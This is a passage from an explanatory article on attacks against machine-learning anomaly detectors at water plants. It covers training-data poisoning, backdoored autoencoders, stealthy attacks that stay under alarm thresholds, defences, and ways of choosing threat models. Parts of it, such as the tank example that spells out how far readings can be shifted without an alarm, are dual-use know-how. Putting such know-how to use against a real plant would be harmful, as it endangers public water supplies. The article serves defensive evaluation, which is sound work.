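| Local outlier factor | How dense the training data are nearby | 0.88 | 0.66 |
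| Angle-based | Angles to nearby training data | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing one moment's readings | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Nearest neighbour | Distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Support vector machine | Position relative to a learned boundary | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Principal component analysis | Error after a linear compression | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Histogram-based | How rare each value is | 0.77 | 0.01 |
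| Cluster-based | Distance to groups of training data | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits separate it from other data | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | Distance from the centre of the normal data | 0.73 | 0.13 |

Contaminated training data lowered scores most for the five detectors that had scored best on clean data. For four of them, random attack records equal to 1 per cent of the training data cut F1 by at least half. In the main training set, 1 per cent is about 2,800 records, or 46 minutes of data at one record a second. An analyst could cause that much contamination by forgetting to remove a single long incident from the archive.

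A few records are enough to mislead the nearest-neighbour detector because it compares each new record with the fifth-nearest record in the training data. Five attack records in the training files can therefore make a similar new one look normal, even if the files also contain many thousands of genuine records. A histogram counts how often each value occurs in all the data, so a few extra records barely change it.

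The test may exaggerate the danger. For ten of the detectors, the researchers split the SWaT records at random into training and test sets, so an attack record in the training data could come from one second before or after a record in the test data. A nearest-neighbour detector would then have an almost identical record to compare with. A future attack on a real plant would probably look less like the contaminated records, so the detector might still flag it.

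In another respect, the test favoured the detectors, because the researchers set every threshold using clean, labelled data that included attacks. A plant may have no such data, and if it sets the threshold using data from the same contaminated archive, the threshold could be wrong too. Adding noise to normal records had little effect, but the researchers tried only one noise level.

### What each attacker needs, and when

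The table includes evasion with a stolen copy for comparison.

| Attacker | Must know | Must change before the attack | Must change during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion with a stolen copy | The finished detector | Nothing | Readings sent to the detector |
| Insider in Walita and colleagues | The training data | 2 to 20 per cent of training records | Pump and valve states reported to the detector |
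| Third party in Walita and colleagues | The training data | The training data, or the model itself | The same states |
| Sensor attacker in Kravchik and colleagues | The detector, past readings and the planned attack; on a reacting plant, the process too | One sensor's readings, over several retrainings | The same sensor's readings |
| Data attacker in Ozbek and colleagues | The inputs and general training procedure | Records equal to up to 10 per cent of the clean training data | Nothing sent to the detector |

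The sensor attacker needs the least access but the most knowledge. A former developer who can reach an unguarded pumping station fits this description better than an ordinary intruder does. The data attacker needs much less knowledge but has to reach the training files.

In every case except evasion, part of the attack takes place before anything goes wrong at the plant. Investigators would need to know who handled the training data, perhaps years earlier, and logs from the day of the incident would not contain that information.

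Poisoning a detector to miss one attack can also make it miss others. Walita and colleagues tested SWaT detectors poisoned with the method of Kravchik and colleagues, running each on the six attacks it had not been poisoned for. In 26 of 42 combinations, the detector missed the other attack completely. They present this as a weakness of poisoning, since an attacker can't rely on the effect carrying over to other attacks, but it should worry an operator that it did so in more than half the combinations.

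### Defending the training process

Kravchik and colleagues tested three defences against poisoning through a sensor. One was to lower the detector's threshold, which forced the attacker to use more false data and eventually made some attacks impossible. On SWaT, they could reduce the threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms. A threshold that low may not stay free of false alarms at a real plant, given the drift that Shi and colleagues found in later SWaT data.

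Having the detector examine longer sequences of readings also made poisoning harder. Ordinary detection declined only slightly, with the average F1 score on SWaT falling from 0.846 to 0.824 at worst.

The third defence was to run two detectors side by side, one examining two readings at a time and the other 22. For the larger of two synthetic attacks, an attacker needed eight false samples to poison the first detector alone and five to poison the second alone, but 62 to poison both. The attack still succeeded, so the defence mainly gives the operator more time to notice it.

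Walita and colleagues discuss defences against backdoors but did not test them. One is to remove parts of the network that are rarely active, although they expect this to damage an autoencoder. An operator could also check the network's internal activity for unusual patterns before accepting a model from a third party, or scan live data for triggers, though scanning risks introducing new errors. They conclude that detecting backdoors is still an open problem.

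The paper's figures suggest a simpler check for this particular backdoor. Twelve pumps and valves that are each on or off have 4,096 possible combinations, but only 88 occurred in the normal training data. A rule that flags any combination outside those 88 would catch the trigger even if the autoencoder accepted it. The operator would have to compile the list of normal combinations from records that the developer could not alter, and would get a false alarm whenever staff used a new but harmless combination.

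Ozbek and colleagues recommend integrity controls on training data and say operators should consider contamination when they choose a detector. In their tests, principal component analysis has an F1 score about 0.07 lower than the best detector's on clean data, but its score falls by only 0.05 in the worst contamination test, while the best detector's falls by 0.44. Principal component analysis therefore looks like a good choice for a plant that can't be sure its archived data is clean. But the tests did not include an attacker who designs the contamination for a particular detector.

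Statistical checks on the data will not catch every such attacker. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) studies the poisoning of data that engineers use to design a controller, not a detector. The attack made the controlled system unstable without changing the defender's anomaly score for the data. An earlier method that changed the data by a similar amount raised that score to about 22,000. An operator who relies on one known test may therefore miss an attacker who designs the data to pass it.

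Dividing the work between people also helps. One engineer could export the data from the historian and store a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A second engineer, who knows the plant, could check the data against the maintenance and incident logs before approving them. This check should reveal an attack or breakdown labelled as normal. Someone who did not train the detector could then test it on recordings that the developer has never seen, and compare it with a simple detector trained on the operator's untouched copy of the data.

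A checksum does not detect false readings sent by the sensor itself. To catch those, the operator could compare the sensor with an independent measurement, such as a technician's reading of the tank level, before each retraining. Comparing each new detector with the first approved version as well as the latest one would also help. In the tank example, the prediction moves by only 2 centimetres at each retraining, which might pass as ordinary drift, but after eight retrainings it is 16 centimetres from where it began.

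A small waterworks may have only one engineer who understands the detector, and that person may approve the training data, train the model and test it. The operator could then ask the vendor to approve the data and an outside engineer to test the model. If the vendor also trains the model, the outside engineer's test is the only check that the vendor does not control.

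## Choosing which attackers to test against

A waterworks can't test its detector against every attacker in the research literature. Researchers who test against only one usually justify the choice by calling that attacker plausible or realistic. They may mean that such an attacker could exist, that one is likely to appear, or that an operator should prepare for one.

### Possible, likely, and worth preparing for

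An attacker is possible if somebody could get the knowledge and access that the threat model assumes. One route is enough to show this, such as a model file on a contractor's laptop. To show that an attacker is likely, researchers need a count of real attacks and the people behind them. Whether an operator must prepare for the attacker also depends on the possible harm, the cost of a defence and whether somebody else is responsible for stopping the attack, so it is partly a judgement that data alone cannot settle.

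An intrusion through a default password is likely and worth preparing for. An engineer could also leak the tank detector's weights, though nobody knows how likely that is. An operator may still prepare for the leak if a missed attack could poison a town, and may ignore people who scan its public website every day.

Arguments for the white-box assumption can change what the assumption means partway through. The argument from state attackers gives evidence that state attacks are likely, and it makes it seem possible that a state would have the detector's weights. It doesn't settle whether a waterworks should pay for a detector that can withstand such an attacker.

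### How nuclear regulators draw the line

Nuclear regulators have to define in writing the attackers a plant must be able to defeat, which they call a design basis threat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) explains how the agency chose its own. Staff consider tactics that potential attackers have used, discussed or trained for, and intelligence and law enforcement agencies review the choice. The staff analysed group sizes in hundreds of terrorist attacks, including the few very large ones, to decide how many attackers a plant must face. The agency does not intend the result to cover the "worst case", because people can imagine attacks without limit.

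The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires nuclear plants to defend only against attacks that private guards could reasonably be expected to stop. About 820 public comments asked it to consider steel barriers or something similar. Even after the attacks of September 2001, it did not require plants to shoot down aircraft, since that would take military weapons, but it ordered them to limit the damage from a crash. An operator may therefore not have to stop a type of attack even if it has happened before and would be very harmful.

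Public Citizen, an advocacy group, argued in a court brief that the rule should not depend on what private guards can reasonably be expected to handle. The objection has some force, because the guards' strength does not affect how dangerous an attack is. The agency answers that other parts of the government are responsible for attacks the guards cannot handle. A small waterworks may have no such backup against a state that has stolen its detector's weights.

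The 2021 guide from the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, separates the three meanings of "plausible". Officials first discard reports of threats that are not credible. They then judge how likely the remaining attackers are to act, and finally decide which ones a plant must be able to defeat. The state's contingency plan covers threats beyond those, though the operator may still have to help. According to the guide, the decision involves weighing caution against cost, and politics and public fear may influence it.

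Both documents include insiders among the attackers they cover. The current US rule (*Purpose and scope*, eCFR, as of July 2026) covers outside attackers who may have "knowledgeable inside assistance". This help can be passive, such as providing information, or active, such as opening doors or disabling alarms. The 2007 revision removed the word "individual" so that the rule could cover several insiders working together. The rule also lists an internal threat and a cyber attack separately.

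The IAEA counts anyone with authorised access to a facility or to sensitive information as a potential insider. It warns about contractors, people who take a job planning to misuse it later, and insiders who work with outsiders. By this definition, a vendor's data scientist who holds a detector's weights could be an insider without visiting the plant.

Passive help could include handing over a copy of a detector, but the US rule does not mention detectors that use process data. The attackers it describes know enough about the plant to identify the equipment or locations they need. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps further details about the attackers in restricted documents, so the public can't tell whether those documents cover such detectors.

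### Security levels for other plants

For ordinary factories and waterworks, the closest equivalent is IEC 62443, an international series of security standards for industrial control systems. Its security levels match a plant's protections to the strength of a potential attacker, according to an overview by the IEC, the standards body that helps develop it. The table follows the wording in *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* for levels 0 to 3 and in a paper by ISAGCA, an industry alliance, for level 4.

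| Level | Protects against | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing in particular | – | – | – | – |
| 1 | Casual or accidental violations | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | Deliberate attacks | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| 3 | Deliberate attacks | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial control | Moderate |
| 4 | Deliberate attacks | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial control | High |

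An operator divides the plant into zones, assesses the risk to each, and sets a target security level for each zone and for the links between them. The level can differ across seven kinds of requirement, such as system integrity and data confidentiality. The IEC gives the example of a zone that needs level 3 for several requirements but only level 1 for confidentiality, because secrecy is not a goal there.

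These targets could help an operator choose a threat model. If a waterworks stores its detector's weights in a zone with level 1 for confidentiality, it has protected them only against casual or accidental disclosure and should assume that a deliberate attacker who reaches the zone can read them. At level 4, it would have better grounds for testing mainly against attackers who lack the weights, provided the vendor's copy is equally safe.

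The scale doesn't fit hostile insiders well. A help page for PLCnext, an industrial control platform, puts operators and maintenance staff at level 1 because they cause harm through carelessness. A hostile technician may have specialist skills and strong motivation but simple means and very little money, and no level on the scale matches that combination. Boden, who attacked the Maroochy sewage system with a stolen radio and a laptop, is hard to place for the same reason.

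Industry bodies also argue about the minimum level of protection. ISA's *Commercial Off-the-Shelf Components Need Elevated Cybersecurity Protection* (2024) announced a paper calling for at least level 2 in ready-made components. At that level, a component should withstand deliberate attackers with simple means and generic skills. An attacker with a copy of the detector and the expertise to use it is much more capable than the attackers this level covers.

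### Which documents mention the detector

| Document | How it describes attackers | Knowledge of a detector |
|---|---|---|
| US design basis threat | Tactics, equipment, inside help, knowledge of the site | Not in the public rule |
| IAEA guide | Motivation, intent and capabilities | Not among the capabilities it lists |
| IEC 62443 security levels | Means, resources, skills and motivation | Not part of the scale |
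| NIST guide to operational technology | Insiders, by authorisation and position | Not part of its definition of an insider |
| NIST taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, 2025 | Knowledge and capabilities | Yes, as white-box, grey-box and black-box |

Only the NIST taxonomy classifies attackers by what they know about a model, but it covers machine learning in general and doesn't specify which attacker a waterworks should prepare for. The nuclear rule and the industrial standard help plants choose which attackers to prepare for, but they don't cover what those attackers know about the detector. A researcher can therefore cite official documents to justify testing against an insider, but needs another argument for assuming that the insider has the detector's weights.

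### Three attackers and an unknown share

An operator who wants to prepare for the most harmful attackers could estimate how much each kind contributes to the total harm. For each kind, the calculation multiplies its share of attacks, the chance that the detector misses it and the harm from a missed attack. The sum is the expected harm per attack:

expected harm = sum of (share × miss rate × harm)

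The numbers in the table are invented. The uninformed attacker knows nothing about the detector, another has recordings of process data, and the fully informed attacker has a copy of the detector.

| Attacker | Share of attacks | Miss rate | Harm per missed attack | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 80% | 0.40 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Has process data | 15% | 0.65 | 3 | 0.29 |
| Fully informed | 5% | 0.88 | 10 | 0.44 |
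| Total | 100% | | | 1.05 |

The fully informed attacker carries out 5 per cent of attacks but causes 42 per cent of the expected harm. If this attacker's share of attacks were only 1 per cent and the uninformed attacker's were 84 per cent, total expected harm would fall to about 0.72, and the fully informed attacker would cause 12 per cent of it.

The difference could change what the operator buys. For example, it might be able to afford only one of two remedies, one that halves the miss rate for uninformed attackers or one that halves it for fully informed attackers.

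| Share of fully informed attackers | Harm avoided by the remedy for uninformed attackers | Harm avoided by the remedy for fully informed attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 1% | 0.17 | 0.04 |

The two remedies are equally good when the share is about 3.7 per cent. Nobody has measured the share well enough to tell whether it is above or below that figure, and the incident record contains no known case. Even if investigators recognised every case, they would have to examine about 60 attacks on plants with learned detectors and find no case among them before they could reject a share of 5 per cent at the usual level of statistical significance.

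The harm figures are uncertain too. At a 5 per cent share, the fully informed attacker's part of the total harm falls from 42 to 18 per cent if a missed attack causes a harm of 3 instead of 10. In the recorded cases, knowledge and damage were only loosely related. The shares may also change in response to the defences, because an attacker who keeps getting caught has a reason to look for a copy of the detector.

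The miss rates are easier to obtain because researchers can measure them in experiments. The last two miss rates in the example are close to what Erba and colleagues' results imply for attackers who control one PLC on WADI, although those results are for missed time steps, not missed attacks.

An operator doesn't have to decide by expected harm alone. A town with only one source of water might prepare for a 1 per cent attacker because it couldn't recover from a single successful attack. It would then want to know how much damage that attacker could do.

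### How far an undetected attacker can go

*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) proposed a way to measure this without estimating anybody's share of attacks. Its attacker knows the detector's model, test and thresholds, and always keeps the score below the threshold. If the operator lowers the threshold, the attacker makes the attack gentler. Recall against this attacker is by definition always zero, so it is useless as a measure.

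They measure two other things:

- the largest deviation that the attacker can cause per unit of time without raising an alarm;
- the average time between false alarms, which is the length of a period of normal operation divided by the number of false alarms in it.

A detector is better than another if it allows less deviation for the same time between false alarms.

The tank shows how much the type of test can matter. Suppose the detector predicts each level from the previous reported level and the flows. One version raises an alarm whenever the residual r exceeds 5 centimetres. The other keeps a running total S, which starts at zero, and raises an alarm when S exceeds 5:

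new S = max(0, old S + |r| − 1)

Subtracting 1 each minute stops ordinary noise from building up. Suppose also that both versions raise false alarms equally often. The attacker wants the tank to overflow, so they need to push the reported level as far below the true level as possible.

| Minute | Hidden difference, single readings (cm) | Hidden difference, running total (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 |
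| 2 | 10 | 7 |
| 3 | 15 | 8 |
| 10 | 50 | 15 |

An attacker facing the version that checks single readings can add 5 centimetres every minute, because each prediction starts from the last false level. An attacker facing the running total can add 6 centimetres at first, but only 1 centimetre a minute after that. Both know everything about the detector and neither raises an alarm, but after ten minutes the first has hidden more than three times as much water as the second.

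Urbina and colleagues found the same pattern on a real water tank in a testbed. The tank would overflow if the true level rose 0.3 metres above the reported level. A detector that checked single readings could prevent this only with a threshold so low that it caused many false alarms. A detector that kept a running total prevented it with one false alarm every 170 minutes. That is still more than eight a day, and the estimate rests on only about three false alarms in eight hours of normal operation.

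A test on water acidity shows how misleading a detection rate can be. A linear model with a running total caught every attack in the first round. When the attacker was allowed to adapt, they could get past a linear model and push the pH below 5 within four minutes, which is acidic enough to damage the plant's filter membranes. Against the best nonlinear model, this took more than five minutes. None of the models could prevent it indefinitely, so the operators would have had to notice the problem some other way.

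Sometimes the best defence is outside the detector. In a simulated power grid, the attacker interfered with equipment that helps keep the frequency at 60 hertz. A controller that reacted only to the current error allowed a lasting deviation, but one that also reacted to the accumulated error brought the frequency back to normal, because the attacker had to stop interfering to stay undetected. The second controller did not help against false sensor readings, and it still allowed a short deviation, which can be enough to damage generators.

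The measure can't separate good detectors from bad ones against a covert attack by someone who controls every sensor and actuator, because every detector would miss it. It also depends on finding the attacker's best move, which is easy with a simple formula but hard with a neural network.

An operator could use the same measure for a less informed attacker by having the attacker guess the detector's threshold and counting only the attempts that stay hidden. Comparing the results for the two attackers would show how much further knowledge of the detector lets an attacker move the water level, in centimetres, or the acidity.

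### Eleven detectors on a real plant

Urbina and colleagues consider real plant data best for counting false alarms and simulations best for trying out attacks, with testbeds in between. But results from a simulation may not apply to a real plant, and a study from October 2026 tests whether they do.

In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical plant (the Tennessee Eastman process) and on data from a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. Before seeing any results, Blakely capped each detector's false alarms at 0.1 per cent of normal readings, or about three a day at one reading every 30 seconds.

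The attacks are artificial changes to recorded data, and Blakely built them the same way for both plants. They come in four grades, based on what the attacker knows about the process. For example, one attacker knows only the normal range of each signal, while another understands the physics and how the signals affect each other. None of the attackers knows the detector. The grade mainly determines how large the changes are, so the study doesn't isolate the value of the attacker's knowledge.

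The table shows the share of altered readings that the best detector of each type flags when the attacker understands the physics. The classical detectors include principal component analysis, and the neural ones are an autoencoder and an LSTM.

| Attack | Classical, simulator | Classical, real plant | Neural, simulator | Neural, real plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating flow | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
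| Small changes to settings, as an operator might make | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Unstable control loop | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Linked signals moved together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Gradual loss of sensor precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Replay | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

In most cases, the neural detectors did far worse on the real plant. At least one classical detector still caught five of the six attacks that the classical detectors had caught on the simulator, but an operator would not know in advance which one would do so. Detection of the oscillating-flow attack fell almost to zero, although an operator relying on the simulator would have expected to catch every altered reading.

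Replay evaded every type of detector on both plants, including two types not shown here. It requires no knowledge of the detector, so a researcher who tests only a white-box attacker could miss a much simpler attack that works just as well.

The detectors' ranking carried over better than their detection rates, although about 22 per cent of detector pairs changed places and the evidence for a link between the rankings is weak. Rankings agreed less between two attacks on the same plant (typically 0.42 to 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement) than between the two plants under the same attack (typically 0.60). The choice of attacks may therefore affect which detector looks best more than the choice of test plant does.

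The study can't show that simulation caused the drop, because the two plants run different processes. Blakely notes that the test periods were inside the training data and that the recorded controllers could not respond to the changes. The real facility also ran steadily almost all the time, and neural detectors might do better at a plant that often starts up or shuts down.

Blakely also warns that none of the attacks adapts to the detector, so the results don't estimate what an adaptive attacker could do. Urbina and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker, but used far less normal data in their tank experiment. An operator could combine the two approaches by counting false alarms on its own historian data and using a simulator to calculate the largest deviation an attacker could hide. It would need to check the simulator against the real plant before relying on the calculated deviation.

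### What a study should state

*Cyber-Physical Energy Systems Security* (Zografopoulos, Ospina and colleagues, 2021) recommends describing an attacker's knowledge, resources, access and choice of target. For an attack on a detector, researchers should also break "knowledge" down into separate items and explain how the attacker got each one. The table does this for an invented attack on the tank detector by a contractor who has been replacing the flow meters.

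| Item | What the attacker has | How the attacker got it |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Insider with access to one pumping station | Current contract |
| Knowledge of the plant | How fast the tank fills, but not the control program | Working on site |
| Detector's inputs | Level, inflow and outflow | Installation manual |
| Training data | None, but two weeks of similar readings | Recorded at the station |
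| Type of model | A balance of inflow and outflow | Installation manual |
| Learned parameters | An old version, from before the last retraining | Backup on a shared laptop |
| Threshold and alarm window | 5 centimetres for three minutes | The same backup |
| Feedback from the detector | None | – |
| Signals the attacker can read | Level and inflow | Station network |
| Signals the attacker can change | Level only, between the PLC and SCADA | Station network |
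| Training data the attacker can change | None directly | – |

The phrase "white-box insider" would leave out most of this. The attacker has access to the station through the contract, but the parameters come from a careless backup that an outsider might also find. The parameters are out of date and the attacker can't see the outflow, so a test that assumed an exact copy of the detector and every live signal would model a more capable attacker. If researchers can't name a way for the attacker to get an item, they should write that the attacker has it by assumption.

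Researchers should also report results for at least one weaker attacker with the same access. For the contractor, this could be someone who can read and change the same signals but has no backup, so any difference in the results comes from knowing the detector's parameters and threshold. A replay attack is an easy second comparison. All the attackers should face the same detector at the same false alarm rate, stated in false alarms per day. The results should include how far the tank level moved before the first alarm.

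An operator could then combine the measured miss rates with its own estimates of the shares and the harm to calculate the expected harm. If researchers publish only the 0.88 miss rate for the fully informed attacker, the operator also has to guess the other two.
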